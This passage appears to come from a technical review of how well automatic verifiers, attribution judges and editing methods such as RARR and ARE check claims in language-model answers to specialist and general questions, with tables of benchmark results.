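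The system flagged problems in some sentences without refuting any claim. If "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also count as reports of an error, it found 48 of the 86 (55.8%), but its reasons matched the clinicians' in only 38 of those 48. The broader rule also produced more false alarms, and precision fell from 56% to 47%.

### Why precision collapses on the full dataset

Precision here means the share of reported errors that clinicians had also marked, so it differs from the factual precision of an answer. This precision was 56% on the rechecked set, but that set contains only sentences that a clinician had once marked, and 38% of them are real errors. In the full dataset, only about 2% of roughly 10,000 sentences have a marked error.

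The same system found 17% of the originally marked errors in the full dataset, with an F1 of 0.084. Those figures imply a precision of about 6%, or roughly 38 correct reports and 640 false alarms. The system flagged only about 6% of the sentences without a marked error, but these sentences are so numerous that false alarms outnumber correct reports about 17 to 1.

Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the original clinicians missed, as most of those flagged by GPT-5 were in Cecil and Freedman's recheck. The true precision could therefore be higher than 6%, though nobody has rechecked all the sentences that GPT-5.4 flagged.

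The paper gives the F1 for the full dataset as 0.08 in one passage and 0.06 in another. Its table lists 0.084 when only "refuted" counts as an error and 0.057 to 0.059 under the broader rules, so the two passages probably use different rules. All of these values are very low. The share of errors found is better for comparing systems because it doesn't depend on how rare errors are.

### Better search, other models and the web

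Huang, Dai and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. The table gives the number of errors found out of 86. Unless a row names a different component, the system used GPT-5.4, the Qwen3 search method and the medical collection.

| Part changed | Version | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard system | 22 |
| Search method | MedCPT, trained on medical searches | 17 |
| Search method | Two methods combined | 21 |
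| Search method | Four methods combined | 16 |
| Evidence source | Google | 15 |
| Evidence source | Google Scholar | 13 |
| Evidence source | Google and Google Scholar | 13 |
| Verifier | Gemma 3 | 7 |
| Verifier | MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 | 14 |
| Verifier | Mistral Small 4 | 17 |
| Verifier | Qwen3.6 | 19 |
| Verifier | Mistral Small 3 | 30 |
| Reasoning effort | Medium instead of low | 20 |
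| Reasoning effort | High instead of low | 22 |

The search method had a large effect on the score an answer would receive but little effect on the errors found. With MedCPT, GPT-5.4 labelled 65% of the claims "supported" and 26% "no evidence". With Qwen3, a general-purpose method, it labelled 78% "supported" and only 8% "no evidence", so changing the search method alone would raise the answers' factual precision by 13 points. The share of claims labelled "refuted" rose only from 5% to 7%, and the differences in errors found were small enough to be due to chance.

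Web search found fewer errors than the medical collection. The four sources differed significantly overall, but no individual comparison remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The results are therefore only weak evidence that using the web does harm, and they don't suggest that it helps.

In one example, an answer equated dizziness on standing up with orthostatic hypotension, and a clinician objected that the term is a specific diagnosis. The medical collection defines it as a measured fall in blood pressure, which may cause dizziness or no symptoms, and GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when checking it against that source. It accepted the claim when Google returned a UCLA Health article that put the term in brackets after "feeling dizzy when standing up". The article comes from a reputable hospital and suits most readers, but it uses the term too loosely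 to settle this point.

MedGemma, which had medical training, found twice as many errors as Gemma 3, but the difference was not statistically significant, and MedGemma found fewer errors than GPT-5.4. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4, even though the high setting used about eight times as many reasoning tokens as the low setting.

Mistral Small 3 found the most errors, but its explanations were often flawed. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the verifiers' explanations and judged 64% of Mistral Small 3's fully correct, compared with 89% of GPT-5.4's. Human reviewers agreed only moderately with these judgements. Mistral Small 3's lead over GPT-5.4 was also not statistically significant, so choosing it based on this result would be risky.

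Huang, Dai and colleagues conclude that these failures reflect fundamental limits of retrieving evidence and then verifying claims. A test of six models on 86 errors cannot establish that, especially as all the errors come from two medical fields. The results do show that several obvious improvements made little difference to this system.

### Missing, buried and misaligned evidence

Huang, Dai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to problems with evidence, which may be missing from the collection, hard to find among millions of other passages, or in a form that doesn't match the claim.

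To examine missing evidence, they ran the same system on four existing sets of claims, each with its own evidence, and measured how many of the titles in that evidence also appeared in the medical collection. The next table compares this coverage with the verdicts on false claims. A MedExpert sentence can contain several claims, so it counts as "refuted" if any claim was refuted, then as "no evidence" if any claim lacked evidence, then as "ambiguous" if any claim was ambiguous. It counts as "supported" only if the system accepted every claim.

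| Dataset | Evidence titles in the collection | Refuted | No evidence | Ambiguous | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90% | 81% | 6% | 10% | 3% |
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 79% | 8% | 12% | 1% |
| HealthVer | 42% | 38% | 10% | 27% | 25% |
| CovidFact | 14% | 34% | 34% | 9% | 24% |
| MedExpert, rechecked | Unknown | 26% | 16% | 14% | 44% |

Of the datasets, the collection of research papers and textbooks covers the evidence for SciFact best and CovidFact worst. SciFact's claims come from research papers, and the collection has most of the papers needed to check them. CovidFact's evidence comes from public web pages, including news articles and summaries for general readers, which the collection mostly lacks. GPT-5.4 refuted 81% of the false claims in SciFact but only 34% in CovidFact, where it labelled another 34% "no evidence".

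The comparison supports the idea that coverage matters, but the datasets also differ in other ways. HealthVer has three times CovidFact's coverage, yet the system refuted only slightly more of HealthVer's false claims than of CovidFact's. Coverage based on titles is also approximate, since a research paper may contain the same finding as a news article with a different headline.

The scoring rule can reverse which dataset has the higher F1. If only "refuted" counts as reporting an error, F1 is about 0.67 for SciFact and 0.50 for CovidFact. If "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also count, it is about 0.52 for SciFact and 0.78 for CovidFact. More than two thirds of CovidFact's claims are false, so treating missing evidence as a sign of error is often correct for that dataset. In SciFact, many claims have no evidence either way, and the same rule counts them as errors.

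In other cases, adding more documents would not help because no document could contain the evidence. A model may invent a detail that no document discusses, or the relevant research may not exist. For example, Joseph and colleagues' clinicians looked for a trial of grapefruit and two epilepsy drugs that nobody had done.

Search can miss evidence that is buried in a source. For the claim that a doctor may recommend temporarily reducing a dose of Prozac, one search returned a passage about raising antidepressant doses and the heading of a textbook table of antidepressant doses. The textbook had relevant information, but splitting it into passages had separated the table's heading from its numbers.

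To measure how often search results were useful, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge 200 passages from each search method. A good passage had to be about the right subject and patients, come from a reliable source, take a position on the claim and be intact. Only 14.5% of Qwen3's passages and 2% of MedCPT's met all five conditions. Human reviewers agreed closely with these judgements on a sample of 50. The 14.5% figure is less discouraging than it looks, because each claim had ten passages and one good passage can be enough.

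The size of the collection doesn't make false claims impossible to refute either. The system searched the same 30.3 million passages for SciFact and still refuted most of the false claims. Those claims probably resemble the wording of the papers they came from, which makes the right passage easier to find. For MedExpert, nobody has identified the right passage for each claim, so when a search fails, we often can't tell whether it missed the evidence or the collection doesn't contain it.

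Misaligned evidence remains a problem even after a successful search. Suppose an answer says that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, and the passage gives a dose of 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two are consistent for a single dose if the adult weighs between 40 and 80 kg. To check the claim, the verifier has to convert the dose using an assumed typical weight and decide whether the passage applies to adults. It also needs evidence for the six-hour interval.

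Sometimes the missing step is in another passage. An answer may say that older patients need a lower dose of a drug. One passage may link age to declining liver function, and another link declining liver function to a lower dose, but neither passage supports the claim alone. In a third kind of case, the claim is about everyone, but the study included only men aged 18 to 65. The verifier then has to judge whether the result applies more widely.

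These problems can lead a verifier to wrongly reject or wrongly accept a claim. A strict verifier may reject the ibuprofen claim because the numbers differ, while a lenient one may accept the study of men as evidence about a pregnant patient.

### Finance and law

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two verifiers to check 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit users' comments. Finance had the highest share of unsupported claims with both verifiers, but that share was 37.5% with the specialised checker MiniCheck and 13.5% with a general language model. The ranking of subjects was more stable than the rates, unlike the ranking of models in the test by Amatya and colleagues.

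The two verifiers agreed moderately on whether the comments quoted in an answer supported its claims, with a kappa of 0.42. When they checked claims against comments the tool had retrieved but not shown, their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.09. Widening the evidence therefore also made the result depend more on which verifier was used. The test doesn't show whether finance is harder to check because of its subject matter or because of the kind of comments people post about it.

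*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and removes the search. Its legal benchmark gives a model a complete court decision and one claim about it, so the relevant text can't be missing from the collection or buried in a different document. Some of the false claims are that the decision cites a precedent it doesn't cite, or that the court declined to address an argument the decision never discusses. Others add a plausible procedural detail, such as the length of a sentence or the name of the trial judge.

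This design separates a verifier's mistakes from a search engine's, but it also makes what counts as an error depend on the chosen source. If a court decision doesn't name the trial judge, a claim that names the judge counts as an error, even if the name is correct and the court's own records would support it.

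## Tests of automatic attribution judges on specialist claims

An automatic attribution judge receives a claim and its source, so it doesn't have to find evidence. It can still miss support in the source and give a specialist answer a low score. ExpertQA lets researchers measure how often this happens, because specialists have judged the same claims and sources.

### Supported claims that AutoAIS rejects

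Malaviya and colleagues ran AutoAIS on claims that specialists had marked as needing a citation and as completely supported by the citation given. A judge that always agreed with the specialists would score 1.0 on these claims, whichever system wrote them. AutoAIS's average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.78 for systems that retrieved sources before writing, and from 0.24 to 0.28 for systems that retrieved them afterward.

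In the table, precision is the share of claims accepted by AutoAIS that specialists also accepted, and recall is the share of claims accepted by specialists that AutoAIS also accepted. The averages and the recall figures differ, probably because they cover different sets of claims.

| System | Average on supported claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, citing from memory | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
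| Bing Chat | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Retrieve-then-write, Sphere | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Retrieve-then-write, Google | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Post-hoc attribution, Sphere | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Post-hoc attribution, Google | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| All systems | not given | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Overall, AutoAIS rejected 62% of the claims that specialists considered completely supported. One cause is that some claims follow from their sources only with background knowledge. For example, the source fully supports the pool-chemistry claim only for a reader who knows that calcium carbonate is an alkali. An ordinary reader might have to look that up, so the entailment model's rejection is defensible.

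Another cause is support spread over several sources, as in the answer about radiological signs of fetal death. AutoAIS handles such claims badly because its entailment model can process only 512 tokens. When the evidence was longer, Malaviya and colleagues split it into sentences and kept the two that scored highest, so any support that needed a third sentence was lost. Even joined, the two radiology sources might not have supported the whole claim, because neither passage, as quoted in the paper, mentions the gas in the portal and umbilical vessels that the claim lists.

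Claims with multiple sources can't explain why the post-hoc systems scored so low, though. Malaviya and colleagues found such claims especially common in answers from Bing Chat and the retrieve-then-write systems, and the retrieve-then-write systems scored best. Wording is a more likely explanation. A model that writes from a passage tends to reuse its words, which post-hoc systems can't do because they look for sources after writing the answer. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five newer judges. All five more often rejected supported claims when the claims shared few word pairs with the source. The judges also more often accepted unsupported claims that shared many. Godbole and Jia did not test the model behind AutoAIS, but it may well have the same bias.

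### False claims that FActScore accepts

Malaviya and colleagues also used the FActScore method to estimate whether claims were true. GPT-3.5 judged each atomic fact against three passages from Google. The method had an F1 of 0.92 on claims that specialists considered correct but only 0.12 on the rest, mainly because it missed most of the false claims.

Two choices in the test lowered the second score. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.5 to label each sentence true or false, so a sentence with one false fact out of four scored 0.75 and counted as true, while specialists had to consider whether every word was correct. The researchers also counted claims that specialists were unsure about as false. The 0.12 is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-3.5 recognises a single false fact.

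The specialists' labels are another source of error. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 45% of the ExpertQA labels that Huang and colleagues rechecked, but with only 18% of the labels in a sample from Factcheck-Bench, which covers open-domain questions.

Compared with specialists' judgments, AutoAIS underestimates how well specialist answers are supported, and *FActScore* overestimates how accurate they are. An answer that scores low on AutoAIS and high on *FActScore* may therefore not contain the mixture of true but unsupported claims that those scores suggest.

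### Stronger judges on several datasets

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a stronger language model would do much better than AutoAIS, which uses an older entailment model. They used claims from seven datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims from each. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Random guessing would score about 50%.

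When prompted to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, GPT-4 scored 59% on ExpertQA and 82% on AttributedQA, which uses the short-answer questions from Natural Questions. Its error rates imply that it accepted 72% of ExpertQA's supported claims but also 53% of the unsupported ones. It was therefore more lenient than AutoAIS, but not much better at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones.

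ExpertQA's evidence is nearly four times as long as AttributedQA's on average, which might explain some of the gap. But GPT-4 scored 72% on Stanford-GenSearch, a set of search engines' answers to mostly general questions, where the evidence is almost as long as ExpertQA's. Training models on examples from the benchmark raised scores by an average of 12.4 points on Stanford-GenSearch, where the best trained model reached 83%. On ExpertQA, the average gain was only 6.4 points, and the best trained model reached 62%, compared with 60% for the best untrained one.

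Li and colleagues examined 321 wrong verdicts by GPT-3.5 and attributed 66% of them to details the model missed or simple inferences it got wrong. In one case, the model accepted a claim that a man had become a traitor, although the evidence described him as a Party leader who seemed to have fallen out of favour.

They attributed another 27% of the errors to differences between what the annotators and the model could see. Annotators could consult the whole web page and had usually read the earlier claims in the answer, while the model received only selected passages. Giving the model the question or the full answer did not improve its scores. Stricter instructions mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. These percentages cover all seven datasets, with no more than 50 errors from each, so the proportions for specialist claims may differ.

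These judgements are hard even in the error analysis. The 27% includes cases in which the annotator's label looked wrong. One involves the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Li and colleagues conclude that this text can't support the claim, but 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the annotator's label appears to be correct.

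### Why ExpertQA reports an F1 of 0.86

Malaviya and colleagues trained the entailment model from *TRUE* on part of ExpertQA, and its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Li and colleagues also trained a *TRUE* model on data that included ExpertQA, but its macro-F1 on the ExpertQA test was only 57%.

The two studies used different scores and mixtures of claims. Malaviya and colleagues reported F1 for supported claims only and kept ExpertQA's natural mixture, in which most claims are supported. In a later benchmark's ExpertQA test set, 2,971 of 3,702 claims (80%) are supported.

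In *AttributionBench*, the trained *TRUE* model accepted 77% of supported claims and 60% of unsupported ones. The table applies those rates to both mixtures and compares the result with that of a judge that accepts everything.

| Judge | Macro-F1, half supported | F1 for supported claims, half supported | F1 for supported claims, 80% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained *TRUE* model | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
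| Always "supported" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The same model can therefore score 0.57 or 0.80, depending on how researchers report the result. A judge that accepts every claim would score an F1 above 0.86 on any set where more than about 75% of the claims are supported. Malaviya and colleagues don't give the exact share of supported claims in their test, but an F1 of 0.86 is weak evidence that the trained model can recognise unsupported claims.

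Training seems mainly to have made the *TRUE* model more willing to accept claims, whether or not they were supported. In *AttributionBench*, the untrained model accepted 45% of ExpertQA's supported claims and 36% of the unsupported ones, and both figures rose substantially after training. A similar shift would explain why recall in the ExpertQA study rose from 0.38 to 0.91 while precision fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

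### Results from 2024 to 2026

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small, inexpensive judge and a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combines ExpertQA with other sets of human-labelled claims. The benchmark scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A judge that accepts every claim scores 50%, regardless of how many of the claims are supported.

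LLM-AggreFact also includes LFQA, which contains sentences from long answers to the general questions in ELI5. The next table compares the 2024 results with some of the best from November 2026, as reported in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Nimble-v4-max and Decider v1.2 are recent models that return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells GauntletScore, which combines verdicts from three models. The averages cover the ten original datasets but not the one added to the benchmark later.

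| Judge | ExpertQA | LFQA | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 59.2% | 83.1% | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | 59.0% | 85.2% | 74.7% |
| Nimble-v4-max (2026) | 60.4% | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| Decider v1.2 (2026) | 60.6% | 88.4% | 77.7% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 60.0% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

Judges have improved on general questions, but their ExpertQA scores have barely changed. Answer length can't be the main reason, because ExpertQA and LFQA both contain sentences from long answers.

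Several remedies have made little difference. LLM-AggreFact joins all the sources cited for an ExpertQA sentence into one document so that the judge can combine them, yet scores remain near 60%. In *MiniCheck*, splitting claims into atomic facts raised GPT-4's ExpertQA score by only 0.4 points, and rewriting claims to make sense alone raised it by 0.9. GauntletScore's combination of models did slightly worse on ExpertQA than one of its components did alone, at 60.7%.

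More reasoning did not help much either, at least across the whole benchmark. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Its average balanced accuracy was 73.8% with low reasoning effort and 74.1% with high effort. The sample was too small to measure the effect of reasoning on specialist claims, because only eight of its 45 ExpertQA claims were unsupported, and changing the verdict on one of those eight would move the ExpertQA score by more than six points.

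Judges with similar scores can also make very different errors. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later model in the MiniCheck series, both had a balanced accuracy of about 60% on ExpertQA. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 31.5% of supported claims and accepted 46.9% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 46.8% of supported claims and accepted 33.2% of unsupported ones. At these error rates, if 80% of an answer's claims had support, GPT-4 Turbo would on average mark 64% of them as supported, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would mark 49%.

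These errors can change which system looks best. Godbole and Jia ranked the six systems in ExpertQA by their share of unsupported claims, first using the specialists' labels and then using each judge's verdicts. Their correlations imply that GPT-4 Turbo put two of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B put four. MiniCheck-RoBERTa got only one pair wrong, although its balanced accuracy was lower than that of either other judge. Six systems are too few to show that MiniCheck-RoBERTa is generally better for ranking, but the results do show that higher accuracy on individual claims doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

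### Errors and ambiguity in the labels

Some of the judges' apparent errors are errors in the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the 11 now in LLM-AggreFact. It used language models to find labels that might be wrong, reviewed 344 of them by hand, and concluded that 6.7% of all the claims were mislabeled and 9.1% were ambiguous.

ExpertQA had more problems than most. The sample included 100 of its claims, 50 labelled supported and 50 unsupported. After the review, 57 were labelled supported, 29 unsupported and 14 ambiguous, so at least 21 of the original "unsupported" labels must have been changed or set aside.

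If all 21 of those claims were in fact supported, a perfect judge would accept them and so reject only 58% of the claims labelled unsupported. Its balanced accuracy would then be 79%, even if it accepted every claim labelled supported. Labelling errors on this scale could explain about half of the gap between 60% and a perfect score, but not why GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B reject between a third and a half of the claims that specialists considered supported.

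The audit may be biased towards the models. The reviewers saw a model's reasoning before deciding whether the label was right, and checked only labels that at least one model had disputed. They also removed unclear claims before sampling, and warn against applying their error rates to the full datasets.

Many of the ambiguous cases resemble the pool-chemistry example. The reviewers attributed about 20% of the ambiguity to background knowledge, such as whether a reader knows that H₂O is water, and another 38% to incomplete or indirect information in the source. Such cases need a rule about how much a reader may fill in. The rule seems to differ between datasets, so the same judgment can be right on one and wrong on another.

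Cleaning the labels also changed the rankings. A MiniCheck model fell from second to fifth out of nine judges, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. A difference of a point or two on the original labels is therefore a poor reason to choose one judge over another.

### How a weak judge shrinks a measured gain

A judge's errors affect the measured improvement from an attribution method as well as its final score. Suppose a judge accepts a share *r* of supported claims and a share *f* of unsupported ones. If the true share of supported claims is *s*, the judge will on average report:

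Measured attribution = *r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

If a method raises the true share by some amount, and *r* and *f* stay the same, then:

Measured gain = (*r* − *f*) × true gain

The factor *r* − *f* equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. On ExpertQA, where balanced accuracy is 60%, the factor is 0.2, so a method that adds support for 20 more claims in every 100 would appear to gain only four points. On LFQA, where recent judges reach about 89%, the same method would appear to gain nearly 16. A method could therefore improve support equally on general and specialist questions but seem to fail on the specialist ones.

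The effect is especially strong when AutoAIS scores post-hoc systems. Its recall was 0.28 for the one that searched Sphere and 0.17 for the one that searched Google. Even if it never accepted an unsupported claim, a true gain of 20 points would appear as 5.6 or 3.4 points. The wide variation in recall also distorts comparisons between types of system. If specialists found support for 70% of claims from both a retrieve-then-write system and a post-hoc one, the averages on supported claims suggest that AutoAIS would score the first at about 48% to 54% and the second at 17% to 20%, before counting any unsupported claims it accepted.

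An editing method can also change *r* and *f*. If it rewrites a claim in the source's words, a judge that relies on shared wording may be more likely to accept the claim, even if the original was already supported. The measured gain would then be larger than the true one, so low recall doesn't always hide improvement, and methods that copy more of the source have an advantage.

In principle, researchers could have specialists label a sample of claims, estimate *r* and *f*, and solve the first equation for *s*. But when *r* − *f* is only 0.2, solving for *s* multiplies any error in the measured score by five. Godbole and Jia tried a correction of this kind on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries based on supplied documents. It cut the average error in the estimated rate of unsupported claims from 14.4 to 7.2 points for one group of texts, but raised it from 3.9 to 15.3 for another. The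 correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every system, which the ExpertQA results contradict. Specialists would therefore need to label claims from each system, both before and after editing.

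## Editing methods compared on general and specialist questions

An editing method can improve attribution by finding sources for what an answer already states, or by changing statements that disagree with those sources. Published scores usually combine the two effects. Yan and colleagues tested four such methods on three sets of general questions and on ExpertQA, and reported enough figures to separate the effects roughly. They attributed the smaller improvements on ExpertQA to its specialist questions and longer answers, but their results only partly support this explanation.

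### How RARR works

RARR takes a finished passage and doesn't need access to the model that wrote it. One test passage said that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which began in 2014 and reported in 2016. RARR handles such a passage in five steps:

1. PaLM, a Google language model, writes questions about the passage three times, and RARR keeps the combined list.
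2. Google returns five web pages for each question. RARR divides them into overlapping snippets, and a second model picks the one most relevant to the question.
3. PaLM works out how the passage would answer the question and how the snippet would. If the two agree, the passage stays as it is.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites them. RARR then compares the revised passage with the next snippet, so later edits build on earlier ones.
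5. To stay within its limit of five snippets, RARR presents as sources those that together cover as many of the questions as possible.

In the Mathur example, a snippet dated the report to November 19, 2015, and RARR changed only the year.

RARR searches with questions because searching with the original sentence may find pages that repeat its mistake. Gao, Dai and colleagues give the example of a claim that California produces the most peaches. Searching with that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while searching with "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California.

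RARR also has weaknesses that could matter more in specialist answers. It corrects a statement without revising the conclusions that depend on it. In one passage, Homer Simpson had five fingers on each hand and so needed only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion that one hand was enough. In a medical answer, it could similarly correct a diagnosis but keep the treatment recommended for the original one. RARR also tends to keep claims it finds no support for. Gao, Dai and colleagues warn that it is poorly equipped for long documents because its prompts contain no examples of them.

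### RARR's results in 2022

In the original tests, human raters judged attribution before and after editing. The share of supported sentences rose from 35.4% to 43.4% in PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, from 24.5% to 31.5% in its StrategyQA explanations, and from 13.2% to 28.3% in dialogue answers by LaMDA, another Google model. At least 90% of the edited passages fully kept the intent of the original.

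EFEC, an earlier editor, raised attribution more but kept the intent in only 6% to 40% of cases. It removed most of the Mathur passage, reducing it to one fully supported sentence that said the commission was created in 2014.

Gao, Dai and colleagues also tried RARR on texts they expected to be hard. PaLM wrote a technical explanation for each of ten questions per subject from MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects across the sciences and humanities. The table gives automatic attribution scores as percentages.

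| Text | Before editing | After editing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions answers | 45.6 | 54.9 | 9.3 |
| StrategyQA explanations | 37.6 | 45.1 | 7.5 |
| Dialogue answers | 18.8 | 29.4 | 10.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 26.6 | 29.6 | 3.0 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 35.5 | 40.7 | 5.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 37.8 | 41.5 | 3.7 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 36.9 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| ELI5 explanations | 18.5 | 18.9 | 0.4 |
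| News summaries | 18.3 | 16.9 | −1.4 |

The MMLU explanations are the closest to specialist answers, and they gained about half as much as the Natural Questions answers. But RARR's gains also shrank when GPT-3 wrote the text instead, to 3.7 points on StrategyQA and 4.7 on the dialogue questions, so MMLU's technical subjects may not explain its small gains.

The two sets with no real gain, ELI5 explanations and news summaries, are not specialist. Many ELI5 explanations contain opinions, such as how scary music sounds to the writer. Some start from a false premise and need a complete rewrite, which RARR cannot do because it limits the size of edits. The news summaries often concern little-known people, and a search can return facts about someone else with the same name.

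Even on general questions, most failures happen before the editing step. PURR uses smaller models than RARR but follows the same sequence of questions, search and editing. Chen and colleagues examined 20 Natural Questions answers that still had low attribution after PURR, their system, edited them. The search had missed the best evidence in nine cases, the questions had not covered the whole claim in seven, and the editor was at fault in one. The other three were unclear claims or scoring errors.

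### How ARE works

ARE, short for "Atomic fact decomposition-based Retrieval and Editing", searches for individual facts instead of writing questions. Schreieder and colleagues note that this allows finer-grained edits than RARR makes. The earlier example about Tom Brady's Super Bowl rings shows how it works:

1. A small language model splits the answer into clauses and each clause into atomic facts. The clause about Brady's career gives two facts, that he is an American football quarterback and that he has won six championships.
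2. ARE searches Google for each fact and keeps the most relevant snippet.
3. A language model decides whether the snippet supports the fact, shows that it needs editing, or is irrelevant.
4. If the fact needs editing, a model corrects it, here changing six championships to seven. If the snippet is irrelevant, a model expands the fact and ARE searches again. For the fact about Brady's position, it replaces "Tom Brady" with "Thomas Edward Patrick Brady Jr."
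5. After a limited number of rounds, a model puts the facts back into sentences, using the original answer as a guide. ARE groups the snippets by clause and presents them as sources.

Editing one fact at a time keeps more of the original wording, but it can leave the answer inconsistent. In an example that Yan and colleagues present as a success, the original answer credits the song "Daddy's Little Girl" to the country singer Kellie Pickler. ARE replaced Pickler with the correct singer, Al Martino, but the next sentence still describes the song as a 2006 single from "her debut album". The edited answer, which has a preservation score of 0.83, now attributes Pickler's album to Martino.

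The splitting step may also suit encyclopedic facts better than specialist advice. Yan and colleagues trained the splitter on 7,138 examples built from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as short links between things, such as a person and a birthplace. When given an ExpertQA answer about several addiction therapies, the splitter produced the "atomic fact" that a client with substance addiction requires a comprehensive and integrative therapeutic approach. This is a broad judgement, and a search for it found no useful evidence.

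Editing methods can also fail on general questions. The splitter extracted "The first book was published in 2008" from a 16-token answer about *The Hunger Games*, leaving out the title, and the search returned a page about a prize for first novels. Yan and colleagues manually checked 50 samples and found that the verifier wrongly labelled evidence "irrelevant" in 23.1% of cases where the fact needed editing.

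### The comparison on four sets of questions

Yan and colleagues compared ARE with RARR and two older methods, EFEC and CCVER. EFEC rewrites a claim using retrieved evidence. Thorne and Vlachos trained it on fact-checking data in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021). *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) introduced CCVER, which checks political claims and searches with yes-or-no questions. In the comparison, EFEC used RARR's search settings, and CCVER, which has no editor, used RARR's.

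The test used the whole ExpertQA test set and 150 questions each from Natural Questions, StrategyQA and Mintaka, a set of complex general questions that often involve superlatives or several steps. Four language models wrote new answers to all the questions, so the ExpertQA answers here are not the ones that specialists judged. The table gives attribution recall after editing for the answers that GPT-3.5 wrote.

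| Method | Natural Questions | Mintaka | StrategyQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 0.598 | 0.557 | 0.354 | 0.343 |
| CCVER | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.372 | 0.292 |
| RARR | 0.649 | 0.646 | 0.356 | 0.340 |
| ARE | 0.670 | 0.716 | 0.463 | 0.412 |

All four methods scored much lower on ExpertQA than on Natural Questions, but they also scored much lower on StrategyQA, which needs no specialist knowledge. ARE's recall was 0.26 lower on ExpertQA and 0.21 lower on StrategyQA than on Natural Questions. When Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, EFEC scored higher on ExpertQA (0.356) than on StrategyQA (0.319).

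StrategyQA answers are probably hard to attribute because they contain inferences. Web pages give the heights of Mount Wycheproof and Everest, but few would state that Edmund Hillary would find Mount Wycheproof easy to climb. Gao, Dai and colleagues noticed a similar problem with obvious statements, such as "video games require electricity", which rarely appear on web pages.

### How much editing adds

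Yan and colleagues also reported each method's recall after it had found evidence but before it edited the answer. Subtracting these scores from the final ones gives the gain from editing. These figures are again for GPT-3.5.

| Method | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 0.593 → 0.649 (+0.056) | 0.302 → 0.356 (+0.054) | 0.305 → 0.340 (+0.035) |
| CCVER | 0.602 → 0.624 (+0.022) | 0.359 → 0.372 (+0.013) | 0.296 → 0.292 (−0.004) |
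| ARE | 0.648 → 0.670 (+0.022) | 0.442 → 0.463 (+0.021) | 0.404 → 0.412 (+0.008) |

All three methods gained least on ExpertQA, but editing made little difference for ARE on any of these datasets. On ExpertQA, ARE had a recall of 0.404 before editing, so nearly all of its final score came from searching. The comparison therefore mostly tests search methods.

The size of the decline depends on the measure. RARR's absolute gain in recall was 38% smaller on ExpertQA than on Natural Questions, but its starting score on ExpertQA was also much lower. Relative to the starting score on each dataset, RARR raised recall by 11% on ExpertQA and 9% on Natural Questions. ARE's gain was smaller on ExpertQA by either measure.

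EFEC may be an exception. The paper doesn't report its scores before editing, but EFEC used RARR's search settings, so it probably started from about the same scores as RARR. On that assumption, its attribution score rose by about 0.04 on ExpertQA and less than 0.01 on Natural Questions. The ExpertQA gain isn't necessarily a success, because EFEC can raise attribution by deleting unsupported sentences, and its preservation score there was only 0.686.

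The differences between these gains are small enough to be partly due to chance. ARE's gains on Natural Questions and ExpertQA differ by 0.014. With 150 answers, changing one answer from no support to full support raises the average by 0.007, so ARE's gain on Natural Questions equals about three such changes. When Gao, Dai and colleagues ran RARR three times on Natural Questions answers, its final attribution score had a standard deviation of 0.012. Yan and colleagues don't report confidence intervals.

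Their tables also disagree. The table of results for ARE with parts removed gives its final recall on Natural Questions as 0.69 instead of 0.670, which would nearly double the gain from editing, to 0.042. The combined score beside it matches 0.670, so the smaller gain is probably right. For ExpertQA, both tables give a recall of 0.404 before editing, but one gives a precision of 0.417 and the other 0.437. ARE's final precision was 0.438, so editing raised it by either 0.021 or 0.001.

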